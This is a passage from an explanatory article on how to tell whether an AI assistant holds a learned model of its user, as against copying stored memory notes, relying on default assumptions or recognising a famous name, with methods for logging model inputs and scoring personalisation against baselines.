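# Telling a learned user model from stored notes and general assumptions in AI assistants

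## What it means for an assistant to know its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many assistants now keep information about a person between conversations, and after some months their answers can read as if the assistant knows that person. One possible cause is a *user model*, which is a representation of a particular user inside the language model. It combines evidence about that person and affects the answers. Other causes can give the user much the same impression.

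Suppose someone asks for a place to eat on Friday and the assistant suggests a quiet restaurant, though the user never mentioned quiet. The product may keep *stored notes*, text about the user that it inserts into later conversations, and one line may read "prefers quiet restaurants". If no line mentions noise or restaurants, the model may have inferred the preference from several conversations in which the user complained about an open-plan office, asked which earplugs to buy and described leaving a concert early. In that case, the assistant would be using a user model. The model may instead have no information about this user and suggest quiet because most people who phrase the request that way want it. It would then be relying on its *general assumptions*, what it takes to be true of a user in the absence of evidence. Finally, the user may be a *recognised user*, such as a novelist whose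 published complaints about restaurant noise were in the model's training data.

An assistant's general assumptions about its users can be quite specific. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, found that its test models placed a user in the United States by default. The default also seems to depend on how it is measured. When the researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, averaged the user representations of three models, one of them a Llama 3.1, over a large set of conversations and got a European man on a middle income, though with low confidence in each trait.

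A model can recognize a user from only a small clue. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model receives. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and a professional background, it recalled specific public achievements for 61–71% of the famous people they tried.

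### Weights, context and activations

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Developers normally freeze them before release, so every user gets the same ones. Any other information the model uses comes from the *context window*, which is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, including instructions, stored notes and the conversation so far.

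*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model then processes the text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. Within a layer, *attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token separately. Only the last token's numbers at the last layer determine the next word, so any information about the user that influences that word must reach that position by the last layer.

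Attention works by matching. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of every token so far, and the comparison yields a set of proportions α that add up to one. The output for token *t* is the average of the values *v* in those proportions:

oₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

This is how a note several thousand words back can affect the choice of a restaurant. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the sum uses only the newest query but every earlier key and value. Implementations therefore store the keys and values in a *KV cache* and reuse them. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) contrasts this cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text, with the weights, which stay the same size.

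Above the first layer, the cached numbers for a token reflect the text before it. An impression of the user that formed while the model was reading old notes can therefore affect the answer even if the model gives the notes' own words little further attention. But the weights and the text fully determine the cache, so clearing it and feeding in the same text again produces the same numbers, apart from rounding differences.

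Information about users appears in the activations of large commercial models. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe training one copy of a Claude model to turn activations into written descriptions and a second copy to turn the descriptions back into activations. The descriptions included traits such as the user's gender. This shows that the information is present, but not whether it affects the model's answers.

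### Two meanings of "learned"

Someone who says an assistant "has learned" their tastes could mean that its weights have changed. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes one such system, OPPU, which trains a separate small module of weights on each user's history. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the large model unchanged and adds a compact set of adjustments. *WASP* (2026) avoids a training run per user by training a second network that takes a user's history and outputs the weight changes directly. Private weights have to be stored, loaded and maintained for every user, and they may need refitting when the user's tastes change. To avoid this, *FleetPilot* (2026) leaves the base model fixed, keeps a dictionary of directions in activation space for each person, and retrieves entries when needed. This method doesn't fit either meaning of "learned"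 very well.

In the other sense, knowing the user involves no lasting change to the model. The model builds a representation of the user in its activations each time it reads the context, and loses it when those activations are discarded. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post, describes the model as starting each conversation with "a blank slate", apart from what it knows of users in general. For the post, researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating-site essays and asked it to infer traits of the writer. It got gender right 86% of the time, against about 50% for a baseline that used only the population's proportions, and education right 79% of the time, against 56%. It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation. Leaving out essays that contained explicitly gendered words lowered its accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. A model with frozen weights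 can therefore infer a good deal about a writer from a page of prose. However, the researchers asked for each guess, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have formed a view of the writer unprompted.

Removing every trace of the user from the context window would distinguish the two meanings. A user model in personal weights would survive, but one in the activations would have nothing to form from. Since assistants normally run on shared weights, the kind to look for in most of them is the one rebuilt from context.

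Stored notes and user models can therefore overlap. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory in the weights, contextual memory in activations and caches, and external memory in outside stores. A note moves from external to contextual memory whenever the product inserts it into the context. The model can copy "prefers quiet restaurants" straight into a suggestion, but to use "wears hearing aids" it has to connect hearing aids to restaurants, so that note is raw material for a user model. With *WASP*, the raw material ends up as weights. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) considers systems that turn a history into a derived record without the original phrases, and shows that an outsider can still infer facts about the user from the system's choices. It is therefore often more useful to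 ask how much processing happened between the text and the answer than whether the system used notes or a user model.

### A working definition

Choi and colleagues offer the most usable definition so far. In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model appears to have inferred that the user is French, because it gives the rate for the euro and, when asked for "the capital", answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model would have answered with the yen and Tokyo.

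To make this exact, let *x* be the conversation, *h(x)* the activations it produces, and *Â* a function that reads some attribute of the user, such as nationality, off those activations. The comparison is with the model's *revealed belief*: what it takes to be true of the user, judged from how it answers follow-up requests ("Where can I renew my driver's license?") and not from asking it outright. *Â* has found a user model if it passes two tests:

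- **Consistency.** *Â(h(x))* matches the revealed belief.
- **Control.** If researchers change the activations so that *Â* reads a different value, the model's later answers shift to that value too.

A user model does not have to be accurate to count as one. Holmov and colleagues likewise focus on how the model represents the user. For example, an assistant may keep recommending quiet restaurants to a person who loves loud bars because its user model is wrong.

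Choi and colleagues caution that passing both tests does not single out one representation, and that the model's "true" representation of an attribute "may not even be a well-defined object". They settle for predicting behaviour across many altered conditions. Viegas (2024) asked in a talk what a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, has detected when it labels the writer of "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. It may be an attribute of the user or only of the words. Holmov and colleagues looked for directions in activation space that represent the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction. The four directions nearly coincided, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A researcher who had looked only for trust could have found a direction that passed both tests and given it much too narrow a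 name.

The definition also doesn't specify where the belief came from. Much of Choi and colleagues' training data states the attribute outright, for instance in an instruction saying that the user exercises a few times a month. A representation copied from that one sentence would meet the definition's requirements of consistency and control. The definition needs supplementing because the dispute is about whether an assistant has done more than read its notes.

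### Five marks of a user model

Five marks separate a user model from look-up. Each comes in degrees, and each calls for its own kind of test.

| Mark | In the restaurant case | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| It combines several cues | The office, the earplugs and the concert together lead to the suggestion; none of them does alone | Remove notes singly and in groups |
| It answers questions no note covers | The assistant also proposes a hotel room away from the lift | Make requests on new topics; compare with no notes and with another user's notes |
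| It survives rewording | "Bought earplugs" and "can't stand the din" lead to the same place | Paraphrase the notes; compare probes with classifiers that see only the wording |
| It changes coherently on new evidence | A happy evening in a loud bar shifts the restaurant and the hotel together | Add, alter or contradict notes and follow the revealed belief |
| It affects behaviour | The suggestion changes when the representation does, with the text left alone | Steering, that is, changing activations in a chosen direction |

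Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief-like representations in general support several of these. They ask that a representation be accurate, coherent (which includes surviving a rephrasing), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The accuracy criterion should be dropped here, because an assistant can represent its user and still be wrong about them. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, and they test it on settled facts.

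In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested how well models combine cues about a user. A simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the user's hidden preferences give each feature a weight between −1 and 1. Any single choice fits many sets of weights, so a good recommendation has to combine evidence from the rounds. Google's Gemma 2 9B, unmodified, agreed with an ideal reasoner at close to the chance rate of one in three. Training on the user's true choices raised the rate to 0.69, and training on the ideal reasoner's recommendations raised it to 0.84. Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well manage without special training, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model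 given several cues has combined them.

An assistant's answer to a question that no stored note covers is good evidence of a learned user model only if general assumptions would have led to a different answer. If the assistant suggests a room away from the lift to every user, making that suggestion to this user doesn't show that it knows anything about them.

The evidence on rewording is discouraging. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test set included negated sentences. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same user age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including a name, an explicit statement and a past conversation, and collected over ten million responses from seven models.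 The responses correlated strongly across cues, but the gaps between groups varied, and the choice of cue could change the finding about bias. A name is weaker evidence of someone's age than an explicit statement, so a sensible reasoner would also show some of this variation, which makes plain paraphrase a fairer test.

Holmov and colleagues found a sharper drop inside Llama 3.1, where probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on other explicit cues and 0.43 on beliefs the model had formed from natural conversation. Part of the drop may have occurred because the target changed from the stated attribute to the model's own guess. Wording can also make probe scores misleadingly high. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that published probe accuracies cannot establish that a user model exists when the wording alone reveals the attribute, though they do not show that one is absent.

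For new evidence there is a standard to measure against. By Bayes' rule, belief in a set of preferences θ after round *i* is proportional to the belief before that round multiplied by the probability of the user's latest choice *cᵢ* from the options *Oᵢ*, if θ were true:

P(θ | rounds 1 to *i*) ∝ P(*cᵢ* | *Oᵢ*, θ) × P(θ | rounds 1 to *i* − 1)

One consequence is that the order of the evidence should not matter. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds and found no significant change in either trained model. Accuracy held when they replaced one choice with a random one and dropped, as it should, when they replaced three. An assistant that only looked up notes would behave differently, for instance by following whichever note came last. Real users are harder to score, because their tastes change and the latest note is sometimes the right one to follow. Herrmann and Levinstein leave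 open what consistency a model's beliefs should have over time.

The same flight experiment shows why effect on behaviour must be a separate mark of knowing the user. The model trained on true choices had more information about the user's preferences in its activations than it used in its recommendations. Across both trained models, a closer match between the decoded beliefs and the ideal reasoner's beliefs did not predict a closer match between their recommendations. When Tsvilodub and colleagues moved beliefs from the better model into the weaker one, the weaker model's recommendations improved but remained worse than the better model's, because it was also worse at using its beliefs about the user to choose a flight.

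## Recording everything about the user that reaches the model

Each of the five marks relates an assistant's behaviour to the text it received, so a test for any of them starts with a full record of that text. If even one line is overlooked, the assistant can seem to have inferred something that the line contained. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking to see the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where Willison lives. Willison also had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where an ambiguous photograph was taken, after realising that ChatGPT could get the town from earlier chats.

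Because the weights are frozen, a researcher who saves the exact text the model received and the model's version can later rerun the same request with one line removed. A copy of the on-screen conversation is not enough, since much of the text about the user may never appear there.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing saved memories, ChatGPT's first memory feature, in February 2024 and launched it in April. The model wrote short notes during a conversation, and the product kept them in a list that the user could read and edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), an account of how the system developed, says that these notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), also told users that they could let ChatGPT pick up details by itself.

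Users' own records show that the model wrote most notes without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 notes from ChatGPT histories that 80 people had downloaded and donated. Only 4% came right after a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". That search would have missed requests worded differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowed for typing errors and covered four languages, and still found no such request behind more than 95% of notes. Someone who never asked ChatGPT to remember anything may therefore have a long list of notes.

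In April 2025 OpenAI added a second source, when a background process it calls "dreaming" began going through a user's past chats and writing up what seemed useful for later ones. To find out what the model was receiving, some users asked it to print everything under four headings, one of them "Helpful User Insights". Willison got several paragraphs on programming interests, cooking and pelicans, followed by twelve lines of account data, including the country, the device, the local hour, the name on the account and the average message length. He cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger, which concluded that the product inserted this summary into every new chat.

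These reconstructions are accurate only if the model copied its input faithfully, and they are evidence only about 2025 because OpenAI has since replaced the system. They still show that an uncanny remark can have an ordinary explanation. For example, if an assistant comments on the user's early start, its input may include a line giving the local hour as six.

The system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 rewrites its notes about the user as time passes. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and restaurant suggestions go back to the user's home town. The company compared the three stages on recalling facts, following preferences and staying up to date. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025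 and 82.8% in 2026, while the score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. All of these scores measure the final answer, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from better notes and how much from a model that uses them better. The rewriting also complicates testing, because notes copied on Monday may have changed by the time the model answers on Friday.

Users of the new system see a memory summary, which they can correct. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes it as a high-level view that may omit details and sources. A "Sources" list under an answer can point to a chat, note, file or e-mail that contributed, but it may be incomplete too. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* states only that relevant information from past chats "may be added" to new ones. It doesn't specify whether the model receives the wording of the summary, a longer version or a selection.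 Some selection seems likely, since OpenAI also states that ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response. Two questions asked a minute apart may therefore reach the model with different information about the user.

An outsider therefore can't obtain the exact input, but can use temporary chats to see roughly what the personal information contributes as a whole. Before the first message, the user chooses whether the chat can draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, or should be "Unpersonalized". The user can ask the same question both ways and compare the answers. Temporary chats never create or update memories, so the test doesn't change the notes. Even the unpersonalised chat may use some information about the user, because OpenAI reserves a limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

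### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours and add the summary to each new conversation outside a project. A few organisations still have that version. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the current design, in which Claude writes short topic files during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers and that the user can open each topic there. This page shows more than ChatGPT's summary does, but it is still not a record of the input, because Anthropic does not specify which topics enter a given conversation. Searches of past chats are easier to follow because they appear in the conversation as tool calls, which are the model's requests to another program, and Claude links to the chats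 it found.

Claude's per-chat memory switch is a safer way to test without memory than an incognito chat. Anthropic mainly describes incognito chats as leaving nothing in memory or the chat history. With the switch off, Claude also does not read its memory or search past chats. The user has to turn it off before sending the first message.

Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches if the user connects them. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), one person's e-mails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude. Google's solution, "context packing", finds relevant pieces and synthesises them into the model's input as needed. The personal part of the input can therefore change with each request, so there is no fixed list of notes to copy. Google says Gemini also determines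 whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer.

Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may take the user for a heavy metal fan because of a receipt for concert tickets that were a present for a brother. If the record left out the receipt, a heavy metal suggestion would look like an inexplicable guess. Google's "Try without personalization" option regenerates a single answer, and a separate switch turns personalization off for the whole chat. Turning it off partway through leaves the earlier messages in the context window, so a clean test needs a new chat.

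### Coding assistants

Coding assistants work among the user's own files, so they can receive personal information from more places, but researchers can also access more of the record. Zhong and colleagues list the account's e-mail address, the name of the working folder, the settings of the version-tracking program Git, and memory files as places where Claude Code can find out who the user is. In their experiments, an index file called MEMORY.md gave the user's name and affiliation and linked to a longer file about the user. Claude never opened the longer file. A log of the files it opened would therefore have omitted the name, which was already in the input.

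Their work also shows how a test can accidentally omit part of the input. When Claude Code runs in an automated test, without a person at the keyboard, it builds a slightly different prompt that leaves out the e-mail address. Zhong and colleagues sent an ordinary session through a proxy, a program that relays messages and can copy them, and used the captured prompt to rebuild the normal one for their tests. They also fixed the version of Claude Code and the date given to the model. Capturing the prompt with a proxy is the best method available to anyone who controls the machine, because it records the text sent to the model and does not rely on documentation or the model's own account.

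The record is likely to be longer than the user expects. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request. The preloaded text includes the developer's instructions, Claude's notes from earlier sessions, the user's and the project's instruction files, and the working directory. None of it appears on the user's screen. The `/context` command breaks down the current contents of the context window by category.

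Copying the files from disk is a poor substitute for capturing the model's input, because the two can differ. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code loads all of the user's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, except certain comments. It loads MEMORY.md, which Claude writes, only up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Claude opens its other notes when it needs them. Users can set up a hook, a small script that runs at a fixed point, to log which instruction files loaded, when and why.

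OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, writes its notes in the background after a session has been idle for some time. OpenAI's *Memories* documents separate settings for generating notes and using them, so a researcher can let notes build up while keeping them from the model, or freeze them during a test. Users could easily overlook another source of notes, their screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional feature in which background agents turn screen captures into notes for later sessions, so Codex can have a note on something the user only looked at. While it is running, Chronicle deletes captures more than six hours old, so the evidence for a note may be gone by the time anyone asks where it came from.

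### The routes to check

A researcher who runs the model from their own program can record all the user information it receives by saving each complete request. With a finished product, they have to separately check each route by which that information reaches the model.

| Route | How to log it | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (the developer's text at the start of the input) | Save the full request, with a proxy if necessary | Often impossible in a finished product; keep them identical across runs, or call the model directly |
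| Custom instructions | Copy them from the settings | Clear them, or use ChatGPT's "Unpersonalized" option or Gemini's switch |
| Stored notes | Copy ChatGPT's saved memories and summary, Claude's topics, or the coding assistant's memory folder, on the day of the test | Turn memory off before the first message; in Claude Code set `autoMemoryEnabled` to false, in Codex `memories.use_memories` |
| Retrieved chats | Save Claude's search calls and their results; save ChatGPT's "Sources", which may be incomplete | Turn off "Search and reference chats" in Claude or "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT |
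| Connected apps | List them and save any items the answer cites | Disconnect them and start a new chat without memory |
| File names and account details | Record the e-mail address, user name, folder path, Git settings and recent commits | Use a neutral account, user name and folder |
| Tool results | Save the whole query and the whole output | Disable the tools, or supply the same saved results in every run |
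| Location and time | Record the date, time zone, country and device | Memory switches may not cover these; fix the date where possible and run both sides of a comparison from the same place |
| Summaries of a shortened conversation | Save the full conversation and the summary that replaces it | Keep the test short, or start a new chat before the product shortens it |

Information about the user can pass from one route to another. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use remembered details, such as location or diet, to word a web search. The results then carry information about the user, and a researcher who saved them without the query could mistake a personalised search for good judgement by the model. An app's content also stays in any past chat that used it, even after the user disconnects the app. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something to delete those chats as well, and warns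 that changes to an app's data may take days to affect the answers.

Shortening a long conversation creates new text about the user. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code does this, it replaces the conversation with a summary that covers the user's requests and intent, among other things, and reloads MEMORY.md and the main CLAUDE.md from disk. Suppose a user mentions early on that a train leaves in ten minutes, and the summary records a preference for short answers. After that, the model sees only the preference, so its short answers would seem to reflect a lasting understanding of the user even though they came from one remark about a temporary situation.

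### When the notes already contain the inference

The same thing can happen on a larger scale with stored notes. Suppose a background process reads the conversations about the noisy office, the earplugs and the concert, and writes "prefers quiet places". When the user asks about Friday, the answering model only has to copy the preference. The product as a whole has combined several cues, which is one sign of a user model, but the background process combined them. Any user model behind the note was part of that process, and the note preserves only one sentence of it.

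To put this more exactly, let *D* be the past conversations, *W* the writer, *A* the answering model and *q* the user's question:

notes = *W*(*D*)  answer = *A*(notes, *q*)

If the notes state the conclusion, a good answer is little evidence that *A* could have drawn it. Researchers can test *W* by changing *D* and reading the notes, without asking any question. To test *A*, they can supply notes that contain only the user's own statements and check whether the answer still reflects the conclusion.

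Real notes contain conclusions about the user. Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify ChatGPT's notes, and it found psychological information in 52%. One note recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Such a note may only repeat what the user said, and the researchers judged 84% of notes to be directly grounded in the user's context. Zaman and Hoque found a clearer case of inference in notes that recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Venkatachary lists "summaries, excerpts and inferences" among the material that helps Gemini answer a prompt.

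Zaman and Hoque attribute the diagnoses to background synthesis, but the notes in both ChatGPT studies came from "bio", a tool that saves memories during a chat. The studies therefore don't measure how much the June 2026 system infers. That system may well infer more, since it works across many conversations.

Researchers can use the user's data export to trace a saved memory to its source. Dash and colleagues searched the export for messages from the bio tool with the text "model set context updated", then followed a link from each one back to the note and the user message just before it. Comparing the two shows whether the note adds anything to that message, though the addition may come from something the user said earlier. Dreaming happens outside any conversation, so its output may not be traceable in this way.

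*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for errors in memory systems, shows how to test the writing and reading of notes separately. It supplies correct results for three stages: extracting notes from a dialogue, updating older notes, and answering questions. A score for the answers alone cannot show whether a false statement came from a bad note, a bad update or the answering model. Tests for inference have the same problem, which can be solved by checking which stage first produces a conclusion the user never stated.

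How far researchers can test the writer depends on the product. In Codex, OpenAI lets users choose the models that extract notes from each session and consolidate them, so a researcher could run the same sessions through different writers and compare the notes. ChatGPT's writer is closed. Dash and colleagues tried to imitate it with three open models, but the resulting notes were only about 60% similar in meaning to the real ones, so the imitation is a rough substitute at best. When outside researchers can't rerun the writer, they can at least record each note's date and whether the user ever stated what it contains.

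## Measuring general assumptions and recognition of known people

If an answer fits the user and nothing in the recorded input accounts for it, the model may have inferred something about the user, made a general assumption that happened to be right, or recognised the person's name. Researchers can measure the effects of assumptions and names before removing any notes. Running the request with no user information shows what the model assumes, and running it under a different name shows how the name affects the answer.

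### What the model assumes about nobody in particular

A researcher measures general assumptions by sending the same request many times, with nothing about the user in the context window, and recording the assumptions in each answer. One answer is not enough because answers vary partly at random. If 55 of 100 such answers recommend a quiet restaurant (an invented figure), then recommending a quiet restaurant to a particular user is weak evidence of a user model.

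Choi and colleagues controlled for default assumptions when building the data for their decoder, a second model that reads the first model's beliefs about the user from its activations. Each example paired an instruction that revealed an attribute, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", with a request whose answer should depend on it. They generated two answers per example and had GPT-4.1-mini judge which attribute the answers assumed, with "none of the above" among the options, which gave a probability for each attribute. They then repeated the procedure with the instruction left empty. An example counted only if the correct attribute was the top answer and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than with the empty instruction. Without the second condition, a profile of an American user would seem to have worked even if the model had ignored it, because the model assumes the United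 States by default.

For the smaller of the two Llama models, about a fifth of the candidate examples passed (78,964 of 399,232). The margin is still lenient, because a rise from 0.60 to 0.62 is enough to pass, and with two answers on each side a difference that small could easily be chance. That may be tolerable in a large training set, but a conclusion about one user needs many more runs and a wider margin.

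The test question can also push the model towards an answer. The request for a story about the user nearly always produced a woman, so it was useless for finding out what a conversation had led the model to believe about gender. Choi and colleagues found two questions that worked for the smaller model, a request for a Wikipedia-style information box about the user and a request for an obituary, and they kept a conversation only if both gave the same gender. They found no sufficiently neutral question for the larger model, or for any other attribute. A baseline therefore applies only to the question used to measure it. Someone who measured it with the story and then tested a user with the obituary could see a shift towards men that had nothing to do with the user. By contrast, the translation models in *ConGA* (2026) mostly chose masculine forms for people of unstated gender, though these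 were people in the text and not users.

Forcing a model to choose makes its assumptions look firmer than they are in ordinary use. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on topics such as unemployment insurance. With no added instruction, the American-made models assumed the United States in 29% of their answers to English prompts, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give a single best answer, the share that assumed the United States rose to 70%.

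The country that the models assumed also varied with the language of the request. Across all seven models under the single-answer instruction, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed the United States and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China. Every request carries some information about its writer, so the baseline should use the user's own wording. Wang and Suresh also point out that a provider may add hidden instructions to requests. "No information" can therefore only mean that the researcher supplied none.

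A match with the default can be a coincidence too. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions with locally varying answers to 32 models in 12 languages. One question was the legal drinking age. A model that answers 21 in Indonesian may have assumed the United States, or it may have given the correct answer for Indonesia, which is the same. They therefore subtracted the share of American answers that such overlaps would produce:

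US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. The models more often added the American answer to the correct local one (17.5% of responses) than replaced the local one with it (6.5%). The bias was also larger after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, than before it. Researchers should therefore take the baseline from the exact model the product uses.

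Some defaults are easy to miss because they suit most users. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), most models gave adult-like answers when nothing indicated the user's age, which an adult user would hardly notice. A model's activations may also encode a stereotyped guess that does not affect its answers, and a baseline that uses only answers will not detect it.

### Scoring an assistant against a guess

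Once the baseline is known, a *skill score* shows how much an assistant improves on it. Weather forecasters use scores of this kind to compare a forecast with past averages:

skill = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

In a hypothetical example, an assistant correctly guesses the country of 70% of its users, and 62% of all its users live in the same country. Always naming that country would give a baseline score of 62%. The assistant's skill is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21, which is about a fifth of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. A skill of zero means the assistant did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it did worse.

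A reasonable baseline is either the score from always giving the population's most common answer, as in the example, or the model's own score when it has no information about the user. The model's own score can be much lower if its default doesn't suit the people in the test. Using the higher of the two is safer, since an assistant shouldn't get credit for correcting a bad default with a population average.

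*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) provides real scores to which the formula can be applied. The best answer to each of its 1,936 requests depends on something the user mentioned in passing in an unrelated conversation. For example, one user mentions having watched Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech live on television, and later asks which sports are good for the heart. The model should infer that the user is elderly. The table gives average scores for four models, first with only the request and then with the revealing conversation added. The last column applies the skill formula, with the no-information score as the baseline.

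| What the answer depends on | Request only | Revealing conversation supplied | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 66% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Field of work or study | 26% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Location | 10% | 83% | 0.81 |
| Health condition | 74% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Religion or culture | 25% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Style of communication | 40% | 77% | 0.61 |

With the conversation supplied, the models did about equally well on health and location. Without any information about the user, they still scored 74% on health but only 10% on location. The health score was high because the judge accepted any answer that was safe for someone with the condition, and cautious general advice often is. On location, the models mostly defaulted to the United States or another Western country. Recommending mobile networks in the right country is therefore much stronger evidence that an assistant has information about the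 user than suggesting exercises that happen to suit their bad knee, provided the country isn't one the assistant would assume anyway.

The gains were smaller when the models received a history of 50 conversations and had to find the relevant one. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 46.9% to 49.3%, a skill of 0.05, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 42.7% to 57.2%, a skill of 0.25. Both scored above 95% when the attribute was stated, so most of the difficulty was in finding and inferring it. These are small models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

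A personalised system can also perform worse than one that ignores the user. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a recommender that was given a written profile of each of 200 users and had to rank one item the user had chosen against 99 others. It scored 0.542 when given the items' titles and 0.510 when given their descriptions. Ranking the items by popularity alone scored 0.697. A conventional recommender trained for ranking scored 0.806, so users differed in ways a system could learn. The recommender with profiles had not learned these differences, although its recommendations could still have looked personal to anyone who knew it had been given a profile.

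Skill has a blind spot, because accuracy counts only the top answer. Suppose a model gives Portugal a probability of 2% before it reads a user's notes and 32% afterwards, while the United States stays in first place. The notes had a large effect, but the guess is still wrong and the accuracy hasn't moved. For a single user it is better to compare the probabilities:

log ratio = log₂ [ *p*(attribute | request, evidence) / *p*(attribute | request) ]

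The unit is the bit, and each bit means the evidence doubled the probability. The Portuguese user's notes are worth 4 bits. For an American user whose probability rises from 62% to 80%, the notes are worth 0.37 bits, since the model would probably have been right without them. The rise from 0.60 to 0.62 that passed Choi and colleagues' filter is worth about 0.05 bits. A negative value means the evidence lowered the probability of the true answer.

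Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a measure of this form for individual test items. They train one copy of a model with the input and another with the input blanked out, then compare the probabilities the two give to the correct label. One reason they don't rely on accuracy is that the share of the most common answer varies between datasets, so 70% accuracy can be impressive in one and worthless in another. Testing an assistant this way requires no training, because the same frozen model can run with and without the evidence.

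Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do nearly this in *Less Is Personal*. They take something the user wrote or chose and compute its average log-probability per token, with and without records from the user's history. They warn that a record can help simply because it is a good example of the task, whoever it came from, so they also check whether matched records from other people help as much. A positive log ratio (a higher log-probability with the records than without) shows that the records were useful, which is weaker than showing that the model learned something about this person.

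The measure needs a lot of data when the attribute is rare. If none of 100 no-information answers assumes Portugal, the estimated probability is zero and the log ratio is infinite. The true probability could be 1% or 0.1%, which would change the log ratio by more than 3 bits. Researchers can run the request many more times or read the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, if the provider makes those probabilities available.

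### People the model knows from training

Leaving out the user's name gives a clean baseline, but it can't show what the name itself adds. Zhong and colleagues measured this with 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- famous people in AI, 23 of them researchers in AI safety or alignment
- invented "twins", each with the employer of one of those famous people and an ordinary name
- famous people outside AI, such as actors, singers and footballers
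- ordinary Americans, from a set of synthetic profiles

Each twin has the same employer as a famous researcher but a name from the ordinary group, which lets us separate the effect of the name from that of the employer. Any difference between a famous researcher and their twin comes from the name, and any difference between a twin and an ordinary user comes from the employer.

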